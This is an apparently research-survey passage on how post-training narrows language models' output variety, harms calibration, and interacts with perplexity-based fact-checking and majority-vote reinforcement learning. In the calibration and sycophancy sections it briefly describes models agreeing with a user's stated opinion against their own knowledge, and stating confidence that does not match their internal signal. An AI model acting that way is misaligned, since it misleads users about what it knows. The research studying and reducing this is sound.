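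Models have been compared with human writers on other tasks. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, tested five open models on suggesting unusual uses for objects, naming unrelated words and writing *Harry Potter* fan fiction. They counted a human response as covered if at least one model response was close to it in meaning. The models covered 35%, 39% and 47% of human responses on the three tasks, while a second human sample of the same size covered about 89% on each.

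A higher temperature raised the models' coverage to between 50% and 55%, but more of their responses then fell outside the range of human ones. The gap was widest for unusual responses, and each model added to a pool helped less than the one before. In the fan fiction, the models more often missed passages with fragmentary prose or with characters from outside the *Harry Potter* books. This is good evidence that these models are less varied than people, but it doesn't show that preference training is the cause, because Yang and colleagues did not test base models.

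Researchers also disagree about how easily users could recover the missing variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request, for instance by telling the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and they didn't measure whether the answers were any good.

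Changing how a program picks tokens seems less promising. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models and found that tokens leading to valid answers were mixed in with tokens leading to nonsense, so any cut-off either discards some valid answers or lets in some nonsense. The losses multiply as the text gets longer. If a cut-off keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11% of the valid texts remain reachable. They also report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

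### Reward scores where raters disagree

Jiang and colleagues also examined the scores that influence training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers, then compared these judgments with scores from reward models, model judges and perplexity. The scores agreed less well with the average human judgment when answers were similar in quality and when raters disagreed about them.

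Jiang and colleagues conclude that such systems assume a single notion of quality and fail to reward different tastes. Their data only partly support this, because correlations fall when a sample contains less variation. Suppose a judge's score is the true average rating plus a random error with the same standard deviation as the true ratings. The score's correlation with the true rating would be 0.71 across all answers but 0.45 among answers whose ratings have half that standard deviation, even though the judge's errors are no larger.

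The result is still relevant to preference collapse. When people like two answers equally, a reward model may give them slightly different scores for no good reason. If the model is initially equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, a difference of half a point gives the higher-scoring answer 99.3% of the probability. An answer can therefore lose out without being a minority's favourite. Schaeffer and colleagues' criticisms do not concern this part of the study.

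### Confidence in correct answers

Calibration can mean two things here. A model's confidence is well calibrated if answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. On a contested question, calibration means that its answers are spread as people's views are. Sharpening harms both in the same way. With the exponent γ from the typicality formula set to 3, a probability of 70% for one of two answers becomes

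0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 93%

On a factual question, the model now appears 93% sure but is still right only 70% of the time, because sharpening doesn't change which answer ranks first. The same sharpening shrinks a 30% minority to 7% when the question is one of opinion.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the factual problem widely known by showing that the base model was well calibrated and that later training damaged this. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six of them on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They sorted the models' probabilities into ten bands and calculated

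ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in band m, N is the total, and the other two terms are the averages for that band. An ECE (expected calibration error) of zero is perfect. The average rose from 6 percentage points in the base models to 19 after later training, and to 22 when the models also used the chat format in which people normally meet them. The increase varied greatly, from about 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 for Gemma 3 4B.

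Accuracy rose by nearly 5 points over the same steps. Sharpening alone would have left it unchanged, so the training must also have altered which answers the models preferred. Sharpening also can't explain why the models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when the user had supplied it. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Moving the answer into the user's message made the models better calibrated without retraining.

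There are likely causes besides a preference for typical text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models favour confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to benchmarks that give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

*BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that overconfidence appears after instruction fine-tuning as well as after preference training. Such training may also make answers depend more on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to phrasing than the base model.

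As with opinions, models seem to retain knowledge that their answers don't express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in base models that corresponds to confidence. In all three model families tested, adding or subtracting the same pattern in the trained versions changed the confidence they stated. The signal evidently survived training, and the paper suggests that the trained models may fail to report it accurately.

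Training can also improve calibration when developers make it a goal. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that the standard trained versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base models in all ten comparisons. Its own method, which trains a model to cover a range of answers, gave the best calibration in 9 of 15 cases. *CALIBER* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for giving accurate confidence both before and after it reasons. The method did well in tests of models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, though on mathematics problems with definite answers.

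### Which stage of training loses variety

Earlier studies attributed the loss of variety to different training stages, including preference optimisation in stories, the reward step in creative tasks and fine-tuning on example answers in reasoning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage. The Think version reasons before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference training.

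Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much their meanings differed. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Example answers | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

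Training on example answers caused the largest loss in both Think and Instruct, which fits the earlier finding that it accounted for nearly all the drop in surprise in OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Karouzos and colleagues link the steep fall in Think to its 2.3 million examples, which came from only two other models. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources.

Preference training can still be harmful. It removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, but Instruct had more left to lose. Think and Instruct are not independent tests, because Instruct was trained from the copy of Think that had already learned from example answers, and it regained some variety from the new data. RL-Zero kept most of its variety, but its training didn't use human preferences. Its stories were judged better than the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for Think and Instruct.

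Some of the lost variety was an improvement. On a programming test, only 38% of the fall in variety remained when the researchers counted correct answers alone, so most of it came from making fewer kinds of mistake. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained after the same restriction. The Think version lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Less variety is probably welcome on TruthfulQA, but on PRISM the measure doesn't show whether the model repeated one side's view or gave a balanced summary.

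*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, published in September 2026, gives reason to doubt that fine-tuning on examples inherently narrows a model. The researchers measured collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a question are the same. For a 70/30 split it is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and if sharpening turns the split into 93/7, it rises to about 0.86. The model's collision probability divided by the human one is 1 when the model's answers vary as much as human answers, and above 1 when they vary less.

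Three of the four models tested had median ratios of 1.61 to 2.92 on three large opinion surveys. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 or more real responses, all four were within 10% of the correct value of 1 on every survey. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Some models were below 1, meaning their answers were too varied, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved both high and low ratios towards 1. Fine-tuning on very small datasets could move the ratio further from 1. One model that started near 1 reached 2.22 before it recovered.

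The gap between the two collision probabilities also provably can't exceed the square root of the divergence between the human distribution and the model's. A model that learns the human distribution well must therefore have about the right amount of variety. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model that gives the minority's answer 70% of the time has the same collision probability as one that gives it 30% of the time.

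These results are compatible with the losses in Olmo 3, because fine-tuning moves a model towards whatever examples it gets. Fine-tuning on survey responses from thousands of people exposes a model to their disagreements, while fine-tuning on millions of answers written by two models mainly reproduces those models' tendencies.

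## Perplexity as a test of truth

A language model can easily predict a statement when its training data contains many like it, and most frequently repeated statements are true. Some researchers have therefore used low perplexity as a sign that a claim is correct. But popular misconceptions are also easy to predict, and a correct answer that few people know can be hard to predict. Experiments on both kinds of case give some idea of how far typicality scores can be trusted on questions of fact.

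### Fact-checking with perplexity

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Lee and colleagues wanted to check claims about the new disease, but there was almost no labelled data to train a fact-checker on. They reasoned that a false claim puts its subject next to words that seldom accompany it in truthful text. For example, a model might give "information" a probability of 0.7 after "5G communication transmits", but give "COVID-19" only 0.0002.

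Their program first searches reliable documents for the three sentences most relevant to each claim. The researchers then train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on all these sentences, without showing it the claims or the verdicts. They call a claim false if the trained model's perplexity on it is above a threshold, which ranged from 15 to 24. The statement that COVID-19 spreads mainly through respiratory droplets scored 5.8, and "5G helps COVID-19 spread" scored 178.2.

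The method correctly classified 75.4% of 142 medical claims and 74.4% of 340 political ones. Most of the claims were false, so calling every claim false would have been right 71% and 77% of the time, though it would never have recognised a true one. The researchers labelled medical claims false if the evidence of the time couldn't verify them, such as the prediction that the virus would die off in warm spring weather. This is reasonable when the aim is to stop dangerous rumours, but a correct claim made before the evidence could verify it would count as misinformation.

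A simpler version followed a year later. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, put the evidence directly in front of the claim and calculated

PPL(claim | evidence) = exp( −(1/C) · Σ log p(cᵢ | evidence, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁) )

where C is the number of tokens in the claim and cᵢ is the token at position i. The evidence affects the probabilities, but its own tokens don't count towards the score. The model needs no further training, and a few labelled claims are enough to set the threshold. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 model with 50 labelled claims, with and without the evidence.

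| Claims | Always giving the commoner verdict | Perplexity with evidence | Perplexity without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 medical claims about COVID-19 | 58.7% | 78.2% | 73.4% |
| 340 political claims about COVID-19 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 72.0% |
| 6,666 claims adapted from Wikipedia | 50.0% | 73.7% | 56.7% |

The right-hand column is the closest to what a pretraining filter does, since a filter has no evidence to check each page against. Without evidence, perplexity was only slightly better than guessing on the Wikipedia claims. It did much better on the medical claims, perhaps because health agencies write differently from people who spread myths. The Wikipedia claims are more alike in style because their creators made them all by altering Wikipedia sentences.

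### Familiar claims and true claims

To motivate their method, Lee and colleagues list a few claims that GPT-2 scored without any evidence. The true claim "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" has a perplexity of 96.74, and the false claim "All dogs speak English fluently" has a perplexity of 328.23, but these sentences differ in subject as well as in truth. The list also includes a fairer comparison, in which replacing "prevents" with "helps" makes the first sentence false and raises its perplexity to 201.10.

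This supports the idea that falsehood raises perplexity, but a change of subject can raise it more. The true statement that Beyoncé is one of the world's most famous singers had a perplexity of 23.03. Switching between true sentences on different subjects therefore changed the perplexity fourfold, while making a sentence false only doubled it.

The list has no true claims that sound absurd, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings, and no false claims that sound sensible. Without such cases, the examples fit the theory that perplexity measures familiarity just as well as the theory that it measures truth.

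The method's mistakes suggest that its scores depend a good deal on how familiar the wording is. Lee and colleagues report that a true claim about a health insurer got an extremely high perplexity because of its odd sentence structure. The claim misspelt the company's name and ended with a sarcastic remark. The method also went wrong when the evidence contradicted a false claim in nearly the same words. For example, an article stating that there is no evidence that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 makes the sentence "Taking ibuprofen worsens symptoms of COVID-19" easier to predict.

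In 2021 Lee and colleagues tested this weakness by pairing each medical claim with its opposite, made by adding or removing "not", so that exactly half of the claims were true. With two labelled examples, the accuracy of the smallest GPT-2 model fell from 66.8% to 53.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The perplexities of a claim and its opposite differed by 122 on average, so the model was sensitive to the change, but lower perplexity did not reliably indicate which version was true.

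Perplexity may be more useful for deciding which claims a human fact-checker should look at first. When the researchers ranked the COVID-19 claims from most to least surprising, more than 80% of the top claims were false at every cut-off they tried, compared with 59% of all the medical claims and 77% of all the political ones. A true but odd claim would then take up some of the checker's time, but nobody would delete it.

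Low perplexity can also pick out facts that are new to a model, provided they follow from what it has learned. For *PROBELM*, Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues (2024) collected facts added to the database Wikidata after various models' training data ended. Each model ranked the real fact against ten less plausible alternatives by perplexity. One item concerns the Brazilian footballer Marcelo, who had played in Spain for years and became a Spanish citizen in 2011. The best of ten models ranked the real fact first in 44% to 53% of cases, depending on the item's wording, compared with 9% for guessing.

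However, the test counts whatever happened next as the most plausible outcome. It has no separate results for events that surprised everyone, which a typicality score would be most likely to miss.

### Questions that many people get wrong

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. A model that has learned from human writing may repeat the misconception because it is the most probable answer. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis.

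The researchers tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, leaving 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more without testing them. The benchmark therefore shows that typicality can mislead, but not how often it does so on ordinary questions.

The best model in 2021, GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94%. "No comment" counted as truthful. The gap was wider for answers that were both truthful and informative, at 21% for GPT-3 and 87% for the person.

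Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave an explanation of what a mirror is, and the largest gave the answer that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models repeat more misconceptions because they learn their training text better. To check whether the questions were instead exploiting some unrelated quirk of large models, the researchers tested questions that had the same form but ordinary subjects, and the larger models did better on those.

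A model can also score high because it has learned too little to have picked up popular misconceptions. When Yuan and colleagues ranked their ten models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the smallest, with only 14 million parameters, came first. It came ninth at recognising new facts.

Nearly all the models in the main comparison had only learned to predict text, so these results show what can happen when models choose answers by probability alone. Lin and colleagues expected that training with goals other than imitation would improve truthfulness more than making models larger would. Developers have since made such training standard, so the 2021 scores don't indicate how truthful current assistants are.

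### The surprisingly popular answer

If the most common answer can be wrong, one remedy is to compare how common an answer is with how common people expect it to be. Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed this rule in 2017. Everyone answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

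Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65% of people say yes and 35% say no. Those who say yes have no reason to expect disagreement, so they predict that 90% of people will say yes. Those who say no know that the mistake is common and predict 70%. The average prediction is

0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 70% = 83%

"No" got 35% of the answers, more than the predicted 17%, so the rule correctly chooses "no" even though 65% of people said yes.

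These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the people who know the answer also knowing that others will get it wrong. If they assumed that nearly everyone knew about Harrisburg and predicted only 10% for "yes", the average prediction would fall to 62%. "Yes" would then be more popular than predicted, and the rule would choose the wrong answer.

The rule can favour a minority's false belief as well as a true one if people, on average, underestimate how many others hold it. Suppose 12% of people say that the Moon landings were faked and predict that 30% will agree with them, while everyone else predicts 5%. The average prediction is 8%, below the actual 12%, so "faked" is the surprisingly popular answer.

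### Surprisingly likely answers from a language model

A single model has no crowd to poll, so Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, replaced the crowd's prediction with the probability of an answer when the model has not seen the question. The score of a response r to a question q is

τ(r, q) = P(r | q) / P(r | "?")

where the denominator is the probability of the response after a bare question mark. One of Goel's examples asks which Dutch city is the seat of the government. Suppose a model gives Amsterdam a probability of 50% after the question and 5% after the question mark, while The Hague gets 30% and 0.3%. The ratios are 10 and 100, so the method chooses The Hague, which is correct. As with the ratio behind a quality classifier, an answer loses nothing just for being rare.

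Goel tested seven base models on TruthfulQA by having each method choose from the benchmark's list of true and false answers. With Llama 2 7B, the most probable answer was correct 34% of the time, and the answer with the highest ratio was correct 58% of the time. This 24-point gain was the largest among the seven models.

However, choosing the most probable answer is a weak baseline, because total probability favours short answers. When Goel divided each answer's log-probability by its length, the same model was right 54% of the time without the ratio. Most of the 24 points may therefore come from removing the advantage of short answers. For the GPT-2 models, adjusting for length made little difference, and the ratio still added 9 to 16 points.

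With Llama 2 7B, the ratio improved accuracy in 28 of the 38 categories, lowered it in seven and left three unchanged. Accuracy rose from 4% to 74% on questions about people who are easily confused with one another, but fell from 75% to 8% on misinformation and from 60% to 10% on politics. Goel points out that in many of the categories where accuracy fell, the correct response was "I have no comment". That response fits most questions about equally well, so including the question does little to raise its probability. The ratio therefore favours answers that are specific to the question, even when the right response is to decline.

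On two tests of everyday reasoning, the ratio usually helped or made no difference, although one model lost a point. This suggests that the ratio doesn't just avoid common answers, which would help on TruthfulQA but hurt elsewhere. All three tests supplied the candidate answers, so they don't show that a model could use the ratio to write a correct and unexpected answer of its own.

### Crowds of language models

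In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) applied the original surprisingly popular rule to five open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters instead of people. Each model answered every question 25 times and predicted what share of the responses would be "yes". The questions covered common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and events after the models' training data ended. The rule gave no consistent improvement, and neither it nor any other way of combining the answers beat chance on the questions about later events.

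Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time on the expert questions, which came from a difficult benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, but only about as often as chance on the other sets. Reversing the rule would therefore not reliably improve it, because the direction of its errors depends on the questions.

The 80% figure also partly reflects how the exam's makers chose their questions. They tried them on leading models and kept mainly those that the models got wrong. The models' accuracy on this small yes-or-no subset was only 5.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. With two options, almost any method that disagrees with the models will do well on such questions. Newer models score much higher on the exam than the ones its makers first tried, so the result may not hold for them.

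Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the rule's failure to the lack of an informed minority. The rule needs some respondents who know the truth and foresee the majority's error, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. The models were also better at predicting one another's answers than at answering correctly.

The researchers tested whether shared knowledge was the only reason models agreed by giving them strings of random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. The questions had no right answer, yet some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with agreement as high as 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding more models to a poll therefore adds less independent judgment than adding more people would.

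### Bayesian truth serum as a training reward

The surprisingly popular rule grew out of a scoring system that Prelec published in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. It pays people for honest answers when nobody can check them. A respondent who gives answer k receives

score = log( x̄ₖ / ȳₖ ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ · log( yⱼ / x̄ⱼ )

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term raises the score for an answer that is more common than predicted. In the second term, yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer j, and the sum over all answers penalises inaccurate predictions. With the Philadelphia numbers, the first term is about 0.87 for people who say no and −0.24 for those who say yes.

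*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used this score to train language models to be less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with a user's stated opinion against their own knowledge. For each true-or-false question, the model produces 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how people will answer. Each response's score depends only on the responses in that group, so the training needs no correct answers or human ratings.

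With a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of test answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Training that rewarded correct answers directly had a similar effect. But the test had only 100 questions, the researchers trained each model once, and three of the five models they tried showed little change on the test. An existing method that trains on correct answers did about as well with roughly an eightieth of the computation.

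The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that rewarding rarer answers more highly reduces sycophancy, because another scoring system that did this also worked and two that didn't failed. But rewarding only accurate predictions, and not the answer itself, worked nearly as well. When they rewarded only surprisingly common answers, the model ended up giving the same answer to almost everything.

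For unusual truths, the more serious limit is that the score rewards whatever the model already believes. If a model is confident that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the training would help it keep saying so when a user correctly disagrees. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the reward would preserve a mistaken belief. The reward may help a model report a correct minority view it already holds, but it provides no evidence that the view is correct.

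Related methods are also meant to reward honesty without an answer key. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answers by how well they help predict another model's answers. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* describes a system, requiring no further training, in which several different models judge an answer and receive larger rewards for informative reports. Mistakes that all the models share would be hard to detect with either method.

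### Surprising facts in training data

None of these experiments ran a pretraining filter on documents that were correct but counterintuitive. The claim that filters remove such documents is inferred from the link between familiarity and perplexity. Judging by the numbers, a single surprising fact would probably have little effect.

A filter scores a whole page or paragraph, while the fact-checking studies scored one sentence at a time. In the handwashing example, changing one word doubled the perplexity of a sentence of about eight tokens. If that sentence were part of a 500-token page, the same change would raise the page's perplexity by only about 1%, since

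exp( (8/500) · log(201.10/96.74) ) ≈ 1.012

A strange but true sentence on an otherwise ordinary page would therefore rarely determine whether the page is kept. Pages in dialect are at greater risk, because dialect grammar and spelling can affect every sentence. Surprising ideas are even less likely to affect the older perplexity filters. The 5-gram model in *CCNet* predicts each token from only the four before it, so an unfamiliar phrase can raise the perplexity score, but a contradiction with something three sentences earlier cannot.

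Quality classifiers respond more to style than to accuracy, as the GPT-3 filter's high scores for unreliable news showed. They seem most likely to suppress an unusual truth when it also comes in an unusual form, such as a patient's forum post about a side effect that doctors don't yet recognise, or a specialist's notes full of new terms. Gao's finding that stricter filtering soon removed text resembling medical abstracts fits this pattern, though the filter was probably responding to style rather than surprising content.

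Filtering might even help with common misconceptions. A false belief that is widespread on the web will appear many times in an unfiltered corpus. A filter that favours encyclopedias could raise the share of pages that correct it, and Lin and colleagues cite Wikipedia as one of the sources for their true answers. This possible benefit is also an inference, and it applies only to truths already found in reference works, not to correct claims that most experts still reject.

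A direct test would use pairs of documents with the same subject, length and style, one stating the common belief and the other the less expected truth. The true and false answers in TruthfulQA would be a good starting point. Findings that experts once rejected, such as the discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, would make a harder test. The filter would need to use a model trained only on text from before the finding was accepted, because a current model's training data repeats the finding many times, and the model would no longer give it high perplexity.

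## Correct minority answers under majority-vote reward

Some recent training methods reward a language model for giving its own most common answer, which suits developers who have plenty of questions but no answer key. Most tests of these methods use mathematics, where a program can check whether two solutions reach the same result. Researchers who have the answer key can then track what happens to correct answers that are in the minority. These answers are in the minority among the model's own attempts, not among people, so they may well be the answers that mathematics teachers would give.

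### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo and others introduced test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, in 2025. The model trains on the questions it will later have to answer, without seeing the correct answers. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
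2. A program extracts the final answers and treats the most frequent one as correct, even if it has less than half of the votes.
3. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely, and the process starts again with the updated model.

Majority-vote reward can raise accuracy substantially. On four sets of competition problems, average accuracy rose from 19.3% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B, from 36.3% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 17.3% to 24.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found majority-vote reward about as good as training with an answer key. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.2% with either method.

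Some of the improvement has little to do with mathematics. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33% of one untrained model's responses contained no answer that the scoring program could read, compared with under 2% after TTRL. On similar competition problems, untrained Qwen3-4B scored 19.3% in one study and 65.4% in the other, but after TTRL the scores were much closer, at 71.4% and 79.7%.

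### Ten right answers out of 32

Suppose that a model writes 32 solutions to a question, an example that Shen and colleagues use. Eighteen share one wrong answer, ten give the right answer and four give other wrong answers. The 18 get a reward of 1 and the ten right solutions get nothing. The usual training method then compares each reward with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

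The average reward is 18/32, or about 0.56, and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Solutions with the popular wrong answer have an advantage of +0.88, and all other solutions, including the correct ones, have an advantage of −1.13. Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

How fast the right answer disappears depends on the size of each update. In the table, for illustration, every update multiplies the odds of the popular answer against all the others by 1.5.

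| Updates | Popular wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 31% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% |
| 3 | 81% | 13% |
| 5 | 91% | 7% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

After ten updates, a new set of 32 solutions would have about a one-in-four chance of containing the right answer. If all 32 solutions agree, every advantage is zero and the question has no further effect on the rewards.

A wrong vote does less harm when the model's mistakes are scattered than when many solutions share a systematic mistake. If the winning wrong answer has six votes, the right answer has two and the other 24 solutions all give different wrong answers, those 24 correctly get no reward. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, give this as the reason TTRL can improve a model even when the vote is wrong.

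### Convergence on the favourite answer

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, majority-vote training ends with the answer the model already favoured. Let y* be the likeliest answer to question x. Only y* earns a reward, so an update with learning rate η raises its log-probability by about

η · π(y*|x) · ‖∇ log π(y*|x)‖²

Here π(y*|x) is the current probability of y*, and the last factor measures how strongly the model's parameters affect the log-probability. None of the factors can be negative, so the probability of y* keeps rising towards 1, whether or not y* is correct.

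The proof assumes that the vote always picks the likeliest answer and that the penalty for moving away from the starting model is too small to matter. That penalty can soften preference collapse. The proof also assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. In a real model, training on one question changes the probabilities of answers to other questions, so the likeliest answer to a question can lose its lead.

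Shen and colleagues recorded nearly complete convergence in one case. After TTRL, Llama 3.1 8B answered 40 competition problems correctly in 49.5% of its attempts, but it solved only 50.0% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. It therefore solved about half of the problems nearly every time and never solved the rest. When the model was trained with the answer key instead, 88.2% of its attempts were correct and it solved 95.0% of the problems at least once.

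He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), whose team includes several of TTRL's inventors, reach a similar conclusion in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* about a wider group of methods, including those that reward a model's confidence instead of agreement among its answers. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. They still recommend these rewards for small sets of questions, where training avoided collapse even when the answers the model initially favoured were all wrong.

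### The correct-answer extinction window

Lin and colleagues followed individual problems through training to find out when correct answers disappear. Across two tests, the three models reliably answered 44.5% of problems correctly from the start, got worse on 21.6%, and went from wrong to right on only 0.7%. The researchers call the early period in which a correct answer can still win the "correct-answer extinction window".

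The clearest example is Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500. Among the problems on which the model got worse or never succeeded, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third. Many of these correct answers therefore started in the lead, not in the minority. The convergence proof doesn't predict this reversal. It probably happens because close votes can go either way from one round to the next and because updates for other problems change the same parameters.

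The reported size of the damage is hard to believe. The study reports that 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems got worse for Llama, by an average of 63 percentage points, which alone would lower its overall accuracy by 34 points. Yet its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The remaining problems would have had to improve by about 91 points on average, but the study counts only 0.2% as newly learned. Perhaps the accuracy figures come from a different point in training or a different way of sampling answers.

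Lin and colleagues detect the window without an answer key by tracking the flip rate, the share of recent rounds in which the winning answer changed. On MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of Llama's samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it fell. The flip rate also falls when the correct answer wins for good, so a fall by itself indicates that the winning answer has settled but not whether it is correct.

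While the flip rate is high, TTRL-Guard gives a small minority-preserving reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. In the earlier example, the right answer would qualify with its ten of the 32 votes, but not with seven. A wrong answer with ten votes would get the same reward. TTRL-Guard also shrinks rewards when the vote is unstable and skips some updates on problems where a disputed answer has become dominant. The table gives average accuracy on the four test sets.

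| Model | Untrained | TTRL | TTRL with minority reward | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 44.1% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

The minority reward alone added 1.8 to 3.5 points. These gains are useful, but two of the four test sets contain only 30 problems each. On one of them, the study's most prominent result, a 54% relative improvement, was a rise from 15.6% to 24.1%, or two to three more problems solved. The method works best when a model starts with 30% to 70% accuracy, because a weaker model may produce no correct minority answers to protect and a stronger one has few correct answers at risk of being suppressed.

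### CoRE

Like the surprisingly popular rule, CoRE is meant to find a correct answer that has fewer votes, but it uses evidence from the solutions themselves. It links solutions that reach the same final answer. A link is stronger if the two solutions use similar wording and the model wrote both with high confidence. A repeated calculation then shifts weight towards strongly linked solutions until one group dominates.

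Larger groups begin with an advantage. If n correct solutions have links of strength c, and a larger group of m wrong ones has links of strength d, the correct group wins only if

c > d · (m − 1) / (n − 1)

With ten right solutions and 18 wrong ones, the right ones need links about 1.9 times as strong. Similar wording rarely makes links that much stronger, but confidence can lower the requirement. The confidence gap that Mehrish and Vascon measured would multiply it by about 0.29, to 0.55 in this example, so the right solutions could meet it even if their wording were somewhat less similar than that of the wrong ones.

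Confidence in CoRE is the average log-probability per token, which is the negative logarithm of perplexity. The method therefore adds one measure of typicality to another. It can help a rare correct answer win only if that answer is easy for the model to predict. If the model is more confident in its mistakes, a correct minority answer is even less likely to win.

Mehrish and Vascon compared CoRE with plain voting, confidence-weighted voting, and links without confidence. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, training each combination three times. CoRE raised accuracy over the untrained models by an average of 21.7 points, while plain voting raised it by 20.4. In a separate check before training, CoRE picked the right answer more often than voting did for two of the models.

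CoRE's largest advantage over plain voting was 7.5 points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 28.7% after training with CoRE and 21.2% after training with plain voting, which was slightly below its score before training. But guessing among the four options would score 25%, and confidence-weighted voting reached 36.2%. The 6.2-point gain over plain voting for Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest MATH-500 problems is more convincing, because CoRE also beat the other two alternatives there.

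When the majority was already reliable, there was usually no clear difference between voting and CoRE. On all of MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 85.0% with voting and 84.7% with CoRE. But CoRE did about 4 to 5 points worse than voting in three of the 42 comparisons, so it isn't always a safe replacement.

### TRUER

Shen and colleagues train a second model, the rectifier, to judge solutions to a small, separate set of questions with known answers. The training emphasises popular wrong answers and unpopular right ones. During TTRL, the rectifier checks the most common answer first. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common, and if it rejects both, no solution gets a reward.

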